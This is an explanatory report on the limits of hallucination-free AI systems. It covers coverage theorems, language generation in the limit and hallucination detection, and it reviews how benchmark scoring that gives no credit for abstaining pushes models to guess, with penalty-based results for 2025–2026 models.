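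Imamura's coverage theorem concerns two computably inseparable sets, A and B, whose members a program can list. Let S be a suitable set that contains all of A and none of B, so that the correct answer to "Is x in S?" is Yes for every x in A and No for every x in B. No computable system that always responds can be sound on these questions and cover both A and B.

Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, mention the standard inseparable pair: programs that output 0 and programs that output 1. Suppose a system receives the text of a program and must say whether it prints 0. It may decline if the program prints something else or never stops. As in the halting problem, somebody can write a program P that runs the system on P's own text, then prints 1 if the system answers Yes and 0 otherwise.

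| System's response to "Does P print 0?" | What P prints | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | Wrong answer |
| No | 0 | Wrong answer |
| Abstain | 0 | No error, but the question goes unanswered |

A sound system must therefore abstain on P, even though anyone can find the answer by running P until it prints 0. So the system can't answer for every program that prints 0, however it handles the others. A similar program that prints 1 when the system abstains shows that it can't answer for every program that prints 1 either.

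A developer can add P to the system's table of answers. The improved system is still sound and answers one more question, but somebody can write a new P for it. So no sound system is the best one, unlike in El-Yaniv and Wiener's setting, where the agreement strategy has the highest possible coverage. A sound system must leave infinitely many of these questions unanswered. If it left only finitely many, a developer could add the missing answers to the table, and the system would then answer every question, which no sound system can do.

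### Provable and refutable sentences

Imamura's main example comes from formal theories, which consist of axioms and rules of proof. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers with addition and multiplication, proves that 2 + 2 = 4 and refutes 2 + 2 = 5, meaning it proves that 2 + 2 is not 5. If the theory is consistent, it never both proves and refutes the same sentence. Kurt Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser showed in the 1930s that a consistent theory of this kind leaves some sentences neither provable nor refutable.

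A system that reports what the theory proves can decline those sentences without missing anything, because the theory doesn't settle them. But the provable and refutable sentences are computably inseparable, a result Imamura takes from Raymond Smullyan (1958). This means no computable system that always responds can answer Yes to every provable sentence and No to every refutable one. To avoid errors on these sentences, such a system must decline some of them.

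The example of programs that print 0 or 1 explains why this holds for Peano arithmetic. If a program prints 0, a step-by-step record of its run can serve as a proof that it does. If it prints 1, the record proves that it does not print 0. A system that handled every provable and refutable sentence could therefore answer correctly for every such program, which is impossible.

The limit doesn't apply to decidable theories, in which a program can determine whether any given sentence is provable. One of them is Presburger arithmetic, which has addition of whole numbers but no multiplication. It can express, for example, that every whole number is even or odd. A system that used the algorithm for this theory could answer every question in it without error. Imamura also mentions the theory of real closed fields, which covers the algebra of real numbers. But the existence of an algorithm doesn't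 mean that a particular language model will answer correctly.

An algorithm can also be too slow to use. Xu and colleagues list Presburger arithmetic among the problems on which models with limited running time must hallucinate, because deciding whether a sentence of length n is true can take at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some constant c. If c were 0.1, a sentence of 100 symbols could require more than 10³⁰⁸ steps. The conclusion again assumes that the model must answer. A model could instead run the algorithm and decline if it hasn't finished within the time limit, which would reduce its coverage without causing errors.

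Running time also doesn't explain some of the errors Xu and colleagues observed. They asked the same five models to list all strings of a given length made of the letters a and b. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter. All five models failed at seven letters, even though the complete answer has only 128 strings and is much shorter than the text they could handle.

### Declining and never halting

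An abstention is an output, so the user knows that no answer is coming, while a program that runs forever gives the user no output at all. What a system can cover depends on whether it abstains or runs forever when it has no answer.

A system can run the program it receives and answer Yes if the program prints 0 and No if it prints 1. If the program never stops, the system never answers. It makes no errors and answers for every program in both sets of the inseparable pair. The same method works for a formal theory if the system searches through all possible proofs until one proves or refutes the sentence. However long a user has waited, they can't tell whether an answer will ever come.

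Adding a time limit turns silence into an abstention, but it also cuts off some later answers. No computable rule for setting the limit can avoid this, even one that allows more time for longer programs. If a rule did, the system would always respond and cover both sides without error, which contradicts the coverage theorem.

Imamura shows that allowing a program to run forever only moves the limit to harder questions. These questions concern programs that can consult a perfect list of which ordinary programs halt. Some of them print 0 and others print 1, and no program that always responds can separate the two groups, even with access to the list. Suppose an ordinary program answered correctly for every member of both groups but sometimes ran forever on other inputs. Someone with the list could see in advance when it would do so and make it abstain instead. The resulting system would always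 respond and would separate the two groups using the list, which is impossible.

### How often an error-free program must decline

Imamura presents the result as an application of classical theorems in computability theory, not a new theorem in that field. The result is a worst-case statement and gives no estimate of how often a real model errs or should decline. The unanswered questions could be extremely rare in practice.

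Bienvenu and colleagues studied how rare an algorithm's failures on the halting problem can be. They considered all programs up to a given length and counted both wrong and missing answers as failures. The result depends on how the programs are written. They cite a proof that, for simple computers whose memory tape ends on one side, an algorithm can be right about nearly all programs, because most quickly run off the end of the tape.

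Bienvenu and colleagues call a language effectively optimal if an automatic translator can convert programs from any other language into it, adding at most a fixed number of characters. For every algorithm, the share of failures in such a language stays above some positive number for all sufficiently large lengths. They prove the same for algorithms that make random choices.

In these languages, banning errors makes failures more frequent. For any target above zero, some algorithm that always answers keeps its error rate below the target at infinitely many lengths. It uses an estimate of the share of programs that eventually stop. At suitable lengths, it runs all the programs in parallel until about that share has stopped, then answers "yes" for those and "no" for the rest, only a few of which will stop later.

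An algorithm that must never be wrong can't use this method, because the method doesn't identify which of the remaining programs will stop. Bienvenu and colleagues prove a positive lower bound, the same for every error-free algorithm, on the share of programs left unanswered at all sufficiently large lengths. The theorem doesn't give a number for this bound.

These results are compatible with those of Suzuki and colleagues, who keep the distribution of questions fixed while the training set grows, whereas here the algorithm stays fixed while the programs get longer. Suzuki and colleagues also use a training set with correct answers, and no program could supply all of those for the halting problem.

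## 2024–2026: avoiding falsehood at the cost of variety, and whether a model can tell when to decline

Undecidability limits how many questions an error-free program can answer. A program that writes without being asked anything has more freedom, because it can choose statements that are safe to make. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) studied whether such a program can learn to produce new true statements from examples alone.

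They describe a game between an adversary and a generator. Both know a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. A language here is any infinite set of strings, such as all the true statements in one possible world. The adversary secretly picks a candidate, K, and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in K eventually appears. After each example, the generator must output a string that the adversary hasn't shown. The generator can check whether a string belongs to a particular candidate, but nobody tells it whether its outputs belong to K. It succeeds if, after some finite time, every output is a new string from K. This is called generation in the limit.

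### Generating from a language without identifying it

In 1967, Mark Gold introduced a harder version of the game, in which the learner must eventually name K every time. He proved that this is impossible even for some simple collections of languages.

An invented example shows why. Let the strings be positive whole numbers, and let Rⱼ be the set of numbers with at most j nonzero digits. R₁ includes 7, 40 and 300, and R₂ also includes 42 and 5,001. The candidates are R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, plus the set N of all positive whole numbers.

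The adversary starts by showing numbers from R₁. If the learner never guesses R₁, the adversary shows all of R₁, and the learner fails. If the learner guesses R₁, the adversary switches to showing R₂ until the learner guesses R₂, and so on. The adversary can arrange these stages so that every positive number eventually appears. K is then N, but the learner has guessed a smaller set infinitely often. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the same kind of argument for arithmetic progressions.

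Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 exactly which collections a learner can identify. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) restates her condition. Every language L in the collection must have a finite "tell-tale" set of its strings, such that no language in the collection that contains this set is a proper subset of L. In the example, N has no tell-tale set, because any finite set of numbers is contained in some Rⱼ.

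Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation, by contrast, is possible for every countable collection, meaning any collection that can be written as a list. In its simplest form, their method does the following at step t:

1. Take the first t candidates and discard those that lack a string the adversary has shown.
2. Among the rest, mark a candidate as critical if it is a subset of every remaining candidate before it on the list.
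3. Output a new string from the last critical candidate.

This works because any candidate before K on the list that lacks a string in K drops out when the adversary shows that string. There are only finitely many such candidates, so after some time K is a subset of every remaining candidate before it, and K is then critical. Any critical candidate after K on the list must be a subset of K, so its strings are all correct. The generator can never determine which critical candidate is K, or whether it has already made its last error.

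### Staying correct by staying narrow

In the example, suppose N comes first on the list, followed by R₁, R₂ and so on. After the adversary shows 7, 40 and 300, all the candidates still fit. R₁ is critical because it is a subset of N. R₂ is not a subset of R₁, so R₁ is the last critical candidate. The generator can output 500 or 8,000, which are correct whichever candidate the adversary picked, but it avoids 43, which would be false if K were R₁. If the adversary then shows 42, R₁ no longer fits and the generator moves to R₂.

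If K is N, 43 would have been correct all along. The generator's safe set grows as it sees numbers with more nonzero digits, but it always remains a tiny part of N. R₂ contains only 1,269 of the 999,999 numbers below a million, and an even smaller share of larger numbers. In other collections, the safe set can become sparser and sparser as the generator moves down the list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs.

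### Consistency and breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether every successful generator must give up variety in this way. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that a large class of generators must do so for most collections of interest. In their main setting, random sampling replaces the adversary. The generator trains on n independent examples from a distribution that gives a positive probability to every string in K and to no others. Their two requirements concern the set of strings that the trained generator can output:

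- Consistency: as n grows, the probability that the set contains anything other than new strings from K goes to zero.
- Breadth: as n grows, the probability that the set contains every string in K that was not among the examples goes to 1.

A program that only outputs "I am a language model" never hallucinates but has no breadth, while one that can output any string has breadth but is not consistent. A generator that is consistent and has breadth can eventually output every unseen string of K and nothing else.

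Kalavasis and colleagues proved that no generator in their class can do this for a collection that a learner can't identify in the limit. The class consists of generators for which a program can determine whether a given string is a possible output, including any system that writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, as language models do. For collections that a learner can identify, a generator can meet both requirements.

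The proof turns a generator with both properties into a way to identify K. In the adversary's version of the game, the generator's possible outputs, together with the examples, eventually make up exactly K. A learner can therefore compare each candidate with this set on the first t strings in the list of all strings over the alphabet, and guess the first candidate that matches. As t grows, every wrong candidate before K fails the comparison but K does not, so the learner would identify K, which is impossible for such collections. For random examples, Kalavasis and colleagues also had to show that sampling doesn't make these collections identifiable.

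They left open whether the result also holds for generators outside their class. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, found a collection for which no generator of any kind has both properties.

Under these definitions, a single possible false string, however improbable, violates consistency, and a single missing string violates breadth. A network that gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability can output any text, so it is inconsistent even if no user ever sees a false statement. The theorem therefore doesn't imply any particular error rate, unlike the floor for birthdays. Kalavasis and colleagues proved a similar impossibility even when breadth is relaxed to let a consistent generator miss any finite number of strings, provided that its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing.

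### What negative examples add

The conflict disappears if the training data also includes false strings labeled as false. A learner can then guess the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. This method fails with true strings alone, because they never conflict with a candidate that contains all of K and more. In the example, N comes first and no true number can rule it out. But if K is R₁, labeling 42 as false rules out N and every other candidate except R₁.

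Gold had shown that a learner can identify any countable collection from such labeled examples. Kalavasis and colleagues used this to build a generator with both consistency and breadth. They take their result as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback, because that feedback can show a model which outputs are wrong.

The amount of feedback can matter. *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (2025) considers generators that can ask whether a string belongs to K. If the number of questions has any fixed limit, they can generate only from collections they could already generate from without asking questions.

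Sometimes a learner can make its own negative examples. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) starts with a hypothesis that covers the true language but is far too broad. Random samples from it are almost certainly false, so the learner can treat them as negative examples and find a hypothesis that allows fewer hallucinations. The learner then repeats the step with samples from the overlap of the hypotheses found so far. The argument works only if the overlap is much larger than the true language, because otherwise some samples would be true.

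### Breadth as a matter of degree

Later work measures how much of K a valid generator can produce. *Density Measures for Language Generation*, by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei, puts the strings of K in a fixed order and calculates the share of the first n strings that the generator outputs at any time during the game. The lower density is the lowest value this share keeps returning to as n grows. Their first algorithm guaranteed a lower density of at least 1/8. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised this guarantee to 1/2 for every countable collection. No generator can guarantee more, because the adversary can always name about half of the strings first, and the generator is not allowed to repeat them.

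This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because density counts everything the generator ever outputs, while breadth concerns what it can output at one time. In the example with K = N, the generator can always output the smallest unused number in its safe set. Each time the adversary shows a number with more nonzero digits than before, the safe set grows, and the generator can output small numbers it had skipped. It eventually outputs about half of all numbers, though at any given time its safe set excludes nearly all of them.

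Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, set a deadline for each string based on its position in the order and didn't count late outputs. For some collections, an adversary can then hold a generator that eventually stops making errors to a density of zero, whatever the deadlines are. The sets R₁, R₂ and so on have the structure that their proof needs. The adversary shows only numbers from R₁ until the deadlines for many other numbers have passed, then does the same with R₂. To meet the deadlines, a generator must output numbers outside the safe set, and these may be false.

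It doesn't need to do this often. If the deadlines grow faster than linearly with position, a generator can reach a density of 1/2 while the share of false outputs shrinks to zero. Suppose the string in position i is due by step i². The number of false outputs allowed after t steps must then grow at least on the order of √t, which is about 1,000 in a million steps, ignoring constants. A generator can therefore achieve much more variety if it is allowed a small, shrinking error rate than if it must eventually stop making errors.

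A generator can also have good average coverage of a language but neglect a whole topic or style. To prevent this, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) requires the generator to cover a share of every sufficiently large region of the language. For some collections of candidate languages, the best guaranteed share is zero. If the strings lie along a line, one generator can achieve the best possible guarantee for every candidate language. If they are arranged in two or more dimensions, achieving the best guarantee for one language can weaken the guarantee for another, so a designer must choose which languages to favor.

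All these results are for countable collections, where some generator always stops making errors. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, studied uncountable collections. For every rate β above zero, they constructed a collection for which the lowest long-run share of errors a generator can achieve is β. This error floor applies to forced answering, because the generator must output a string at every step.

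### How breadth differs from coverage

*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) describes generators by their precision and recall. Precision is the share of outputs that are true, or one minus the selective risk. Recall is the share of the true language that the generator produces, and it resembles coverage in some ways. A guarantee of no errors means little without a minimum level of recall or coverage.

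But coverage is the share of users' questions that a model answers, and a generator in this game gets no questions. It can write 500 instead of 43 without determining whether 43 is true, while a user who asks about 43 needs either an answer about 43 or an abstention. A user who gets an abstention also knows that something is missing, whereas a reader of a narrow generator's output can't see what was left out.

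The two ideas are more closely related when the generator has to complete a prompt. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two candidate languages made of the letters a and b. Both contain every string that starts with a. Among strings that start with b, one language contains those of odd length and the other those of even length. If the adversary has shown only strings that start with a and then gives the prompt "b", the generator can only guess. No fixed number of examples prevents this error, because the adversary can show any number of strings that start with a before showing one that starts with b. A generator that may decline can avoid all errors by refusing such prompts until it has seen a string that starts with b.

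Their general theorem for prompts also assumes that each prompt has arbitrarily long valid completions in every candidate language, so it does not cover questions with no right answer.

Declining doesn't always help. In another of their examples, each candidate is an arithmetic progression plus any finite set of extra numbers. After any number of examples, every unseen number is false in some candidate that still fits, because the examples so far could all be extras. A generator that must never err therefore has to pass at every step. But a generator can answer at every step and make only finitely many errors if it extends the pattern of the two largest numbers shown, for instance by outputting 72 after 50 and 61.

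### Detecting hallucinations from correct examples

To decline only when it should, a model must be able to tell its true outputs from its false ones. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem in the same game. A detector sees the strings of K one by one and can check whether a language model can output any given string. It must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the model can output anything outside K.

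They proved that this is possible for a collection exactly when a learner can identify its languages in the limit. If a learner can identify K, the detector compares the model's possible outputs with the learner's current guess, checking more strings at each step. It reports a hallucination if it finds an output outside the guess.

For the other direction, suppose a detector exists. A learner can run it on each candidate, treating the candidate as the set of a model's outputs. The learner guesses the first candidate that contains all the examples so far and that the detector doesn't flag. A candidate that lacks part of K fails when the adversary shows a missing string. The detector eventually flags any candidate that contains all of K plus other strings. Only K passes both tests forever, so the learner identifies it.

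Correct examples alone are therefore not enough to detect hallucination for any collection that fails Angluin's condition. A model that can output every positive whole number hallucinates if K is R₁ or R₂, but not if K is N. The adversary shows numbers from R₁ until the detector reports a hallucination, which it must eventually do because K might be R₁. The adversary then does the same with R₂, and so on. If K is N, the detector has been wrong infinitely often.

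Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the impossibility with a different collection, in which each language contains the multiples of one number. The theorem is unaffected, but this example doesn't work, because a learner can identify the language by guessing the smallest number shown so far.

### Detection with labeled errors

If the detector also receives false strings labeled as false, it can succeed for every countable collection. It checks whether the model can output any of the strings labeled false so far, and reports a hallucination if so. If the model can output a false string, that string eventually appears with its label, and the detector reports a hallucination from then on. Otherwise, it never reports one.

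This proof requires someone to label every possible string eventually, and it sets no limit on how long detection takes. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labeled errors a detector needs and whether it could tolerate mistakes in the labels.

The impossibility theorem is also less discouraging for abstention than it may seem, because it concerns one verdict on everything a model can output, whereas a model that declines needs a verdict on one answer at a time. For a single statement, correct examples are enough in the limit. A detector can reject the statement until it appears among the examples and accept it afterwards, so its final verdict is always right. But this detector only memorizes, as in Suzuki and colleagues' proof. To answer more, a model must accept some statements it has never seen, and correct examples alone may not show which of those are correct.

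*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that training a detector only moves the problem to the detector, which will also meet new cases and misjudge some of them. That is true, but the user receives a false statement only when the detector accepts a false answer. If it rejects a true answer, the user gets an abstention and coverage falls.

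## 2025–2026: how scoring makes models guess, and what changes when declining earns credit

A model that can recognize its doubtful answers still needs an incentive to withhold them. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots declined or asked for more context.

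A base model guesses because it has to match its training text. These chatbots had all gone through post-training, which could in principle have stopped the guessing. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the guessing that remains to the tests developers use to choose data, training methods and finished models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, so a model that guesses when unsure tends to outscore an otherwise identical one that declines.

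### Why declining never pays when only correct answers score

A question has a finite number of possible responses, some of which are abstentions. A binary grader gives 1 point to at least one response and 0 to the rest, including every abstention. The test-taker may not know which responses earn the point, but has some belief about how likely each one is to earn it. That probability is the response's expected score.

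Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never has the highest expected score when the grader gives it no points. The test-taker knows that at least one response is correct, so the responses' probabilities of being correct add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be above zero. Because an abstention is never marked correct, that probability must belong to a definite answer, which therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

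This holds for any beliefs, however uncertain. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a model guesses birthdays it doesn't know. On average, it earns one point for every 364 wrong guesses, which don't affect its score.

The proof doesn't apply when "I don't know" is the correct answer, as it is for some questions in BBQ, a test of social bias. One describes a Christian and a Muslim who both flee the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The model earns a point for answering that the description doesn't settle it. That point rewards the model for recognizing that the question has no answer, which is different from declining a question whose answer it doesn't know.

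### The penalty that matches a confidence threshold

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is the confidence threshold t. Solving for L gives the penalty that produces a chosen threshold:

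L = t/(1 − t).

This is Chow's rule with losses measured relative to abstaining instead of to answering correctly. The table lists the penalties for four thresholds and applies them to the 100-question test introduced at the start of this report, which has 60 certain questions, 20 two-way guesses and 20 long shots.

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Score if the model answers everything | Score if it declines the long shots | Score if it declines both doubtful groups |
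|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 44 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −12 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −180 | −20 | 60 |

With no penalty, answering everything gives the highest score. With a penalty of 1, the model should decline the long shots, and answering the two-way questions makes no difference to its average score. With a penalty of 3 or more, it should answer only the questions it is certain about. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2 instead of 3, which would set the threshold at two-thirds.

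A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. If declining earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so both systems rank any set of models in the same order.

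Such penalties are old, and some school exams use them. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. The question might end with a note that correct answers earn 1 point and wrong ones lose 1, so the model should decline if it is less than 50% likely to be right. With a closed rubric, the model isn't told how the test scores errors and has to guess how cautious to be. In a talk on this work, Vempala called the goal "behavioral calibration", meaning that the model declines whenever its confidence is below a target that can change with the context.

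### What ten popular tests reward

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests from four influential leaderboards, which they consulted mostly in June 2025. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know".

MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams without an option to decline. Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level only), BIG-Bench Hard, the reasoning test MuSR and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam give credit only for correct answers. In SWE-bench, models try to fix real software problems, and a faulty fix gets the same score as admitting that they couldn't find one. IFEval tests whether a text follows instructions, such as avoiding commas. An IFEval grader could accept an abstention, but that is unlikely and not what the test's designers intended.

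The tenth test, WildBench, uses language models to grade responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A response that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

Automatic graders can add to the incentive to guess. Several tests use a language model to grade answers, and these graders sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct. A wrong answer then has a chance of earning a point that an abstention doesn't have.

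Humanity's Last Exam also has models report their confidence and measures their calibration error, which was above 70% for most models at the time of the review. Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that reports 0% confidence in every answer has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and a calibration error of 100% if they are all correct.

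Researchers had already published tests for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think these tests will have little effect as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing, because a developer who reduces hallucination may gain points on one test but lose them on many. They therefore want to change how the main tests are scored.

### An experiment with the rule hidden and stated

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a change in scoring would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions.

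The method is a consistency check in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether its two responses agree. If they do, it gives the first response, and otherwise it declines. The researchers compared its score with the average score of the same two responses without the check. They first asked the questions with no scoring rule, then repeated the experiment with each question stating a rule that gave credit for abstention instead of an explicit penalty. Each table cell gives the average score per question without the check, followed by the score with it.

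| Model | Hidden rule, penalty 0 | Hidden rule, penalty 1 | Stated rule, penalty 0 | Stated rule, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

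With a penalty of 0, the score is the accuracy. When the rule was hidden, the check lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. But the difference between the first two columns is the share of all questions answered wrongly, which fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its selective risk fell from about 28% to 13%. The check helped Claude Opus 4.5 less, lowering its selective risk from about 45% to 37%.

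With the check, Gemini 3 Pro's share of correct answers fell by 10 percentage points and its share of wrong answers fell by 19. The check therefore raises its score whenever the penalty for an error is more than about half a point. For the other three models, that threshold is between about 0.2 and 0.4 points.

A penalty of 1 favors the check even when the question doesn't state the rule, as the second column shows. Stating the rule also lets the models adjust to it. Without the check, stating the rule raised Grok 4's score at a penalty of 1 from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. All four models declined more often as the stated threshold rose.

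Stating that there is no penalty also makes accuracy easier to compare. With the rule hidden, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions, and its accuracy was 12 points below GPT-5's. When the instructions told both models to always make their best guess, the gap shrank to 4 points. Much of the original gap came from Claude declining more often rather than from a lack of knowledge.

The comparison at a stated penalty of 0 is less informative about declining, because the instructions there forbid abstention. The researchers therefore replaced the consistency check with a prompt that picks the better of the two responses, so the small gains in that column show only that a second attempt can help. The method also requires three steps per question instead of one, and the experiment didn't adjust for the difference.

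#### Higher penalties

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, even though each question included the rule. A program that declined every question would have scored zero, higher than any of the four. The check improved the scores at these penalties too.

A negative score sets a minimum for the model's selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that more than a quarter of the answers were wrong, although the instructions encouraged the model to answer only when it was more than 75% sure. At a penalty of 9, it means that more than a tenth were wrong. As with Chow's rule, a model that had accurate probabilities and followed the instructions would stay below these error rates. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the models were strongly overconfident.

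#### Two models compared at every penalty

Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, given at the start, came from questions that didn't state a scoring rule. The lower half of the table shows what the total score on 100 questions would be at each penalty.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
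| Coverage | 36.8% | 97.4% |
| Selective risk | 56.5% | 78.9% |
| Score, penalty 0 | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score, penalty 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score, penalty 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |
| Score, penalty 9 | −171.2 | −670.6 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher. GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.08 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of under 8%, so only a user who is almost indifferent to false answers should prefer o4-mini. But GPT-5-mini also answered too often for a penalty of 1, since its score at that penalty is below zero.

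When told always to guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of questions correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. So GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate all along, but its abstentions had hidden this. It had also mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered nearly all the questions it would otherwise have declined, which added about 6 percentage points of correct answers and 56 of wrong ones, so fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were right.

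### Which tests penalize errors in late 2026

AA-Omniscience, a factual test from Artificial Analysis, uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers in its main result, the net score. Artificial Analysis (2025) justified the penalty as Kalai and colleagues did, arguing that without one, models and the laboratories that train them have an incentive to attempt every question.

In the first results, only four of 40 models had a positive score, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 13 points out of a possible 100, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The November scores are from version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis introduced in October after removing questions that had become too easy. Most models score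 lower on this version than on the original, so the progress is probably larger than the difference in scores.

The test's "hallucination rate" is still the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. Gemini 4 Carbon's published score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly, so its score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Excluding partly correct answers, about 7% of the answers Carbon gave were wrong, compared with 24% of Fable's.

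Fable gives more correct answers, but Carbon scores higher at any penalty above about 0.5, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 35%. A user who checks every answer might reasonably choose Fable, while one who acts on the answers without checking them has good reason to choose Carbon.

A model's hallucination rate can fall without its accuracy falling too. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 percentage points higher. Together, these changes imply that wrong answers fell by at least 44%.

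#### A small weight in the overall index

Most readers see a model's overall ranking before they see its score on any single test. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its main index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. AA-Omniscience accounts for 15% of the index, but its net score isn't included. Instead, accuracy counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. That 5% is the only part of the index that explicitly gives credit for declining.

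As the 100-question test showed, a model's hallucination rate can get worse when it learns more answers, and this can lower its index score. Take a model with results like Fable's: 68 correct answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions per 100 questions. It gets 6.8 index points for accuracy and 1.56 for its hallucination rate, 8.36 in total. Suppose it now correctly answers one of the questions it had declined. Its accuracy points rise to 6.9, but its hallucination rate also rises, because the same 22 errors are divided by 31 questions not answered correctly instead of 32. Its points for that rate fall to 1.45, so its total drops slightly to 8.35, while its net score would rise from 46 to 47.

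Most other tests in the index still score an abstention like an error. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam that makes up 10% of the index, asks for a confidence score with each answer, but its main result counts only correct answers. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, lets models abandon impossible tasks, but its instructions forbid abandoning a task just because it is difficult.

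#### Zero for a false claim

Some newer tests give no credit for work that contains a serious falsehood. Harvey LAB-AA, which is not part of the main index, gives a model 120 private legal assignments. Three judges check the work against a list of requirements, and a material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. Developers have started to advertise their results on it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2.

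This rule penalizes a false claim within a piece of work but doesn't reward declining the assignment. A legal memo with an invented citation gets zero, and so does an empty submission. As with binary graders, a model should therefore submit something if it has any chance of passing. The rule does give it a reason to leave out a doubtful citation that isn't required.

#### What developers report

Developers have begun to publish more than accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 listed correct answers, errors and abstentions on SimpleQA separately. Anthropic's 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one, the same penalty as in AA-Omniscience.

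Accuracy alone is still a common headline figure. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's Gemini 3 announcement, which reported SimpleQA results this way even though the test's designers meant it to separate errors from abstentions.

### Whether stated penalties suit real users

Real users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers, so Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. But they argue that a model must first be able to adjust its caution, and that a stated rule is a clear way to test this. A company could then describe the stakes in its instructions to the model, for example by asking for more caution in a medical service than in a quiz game.

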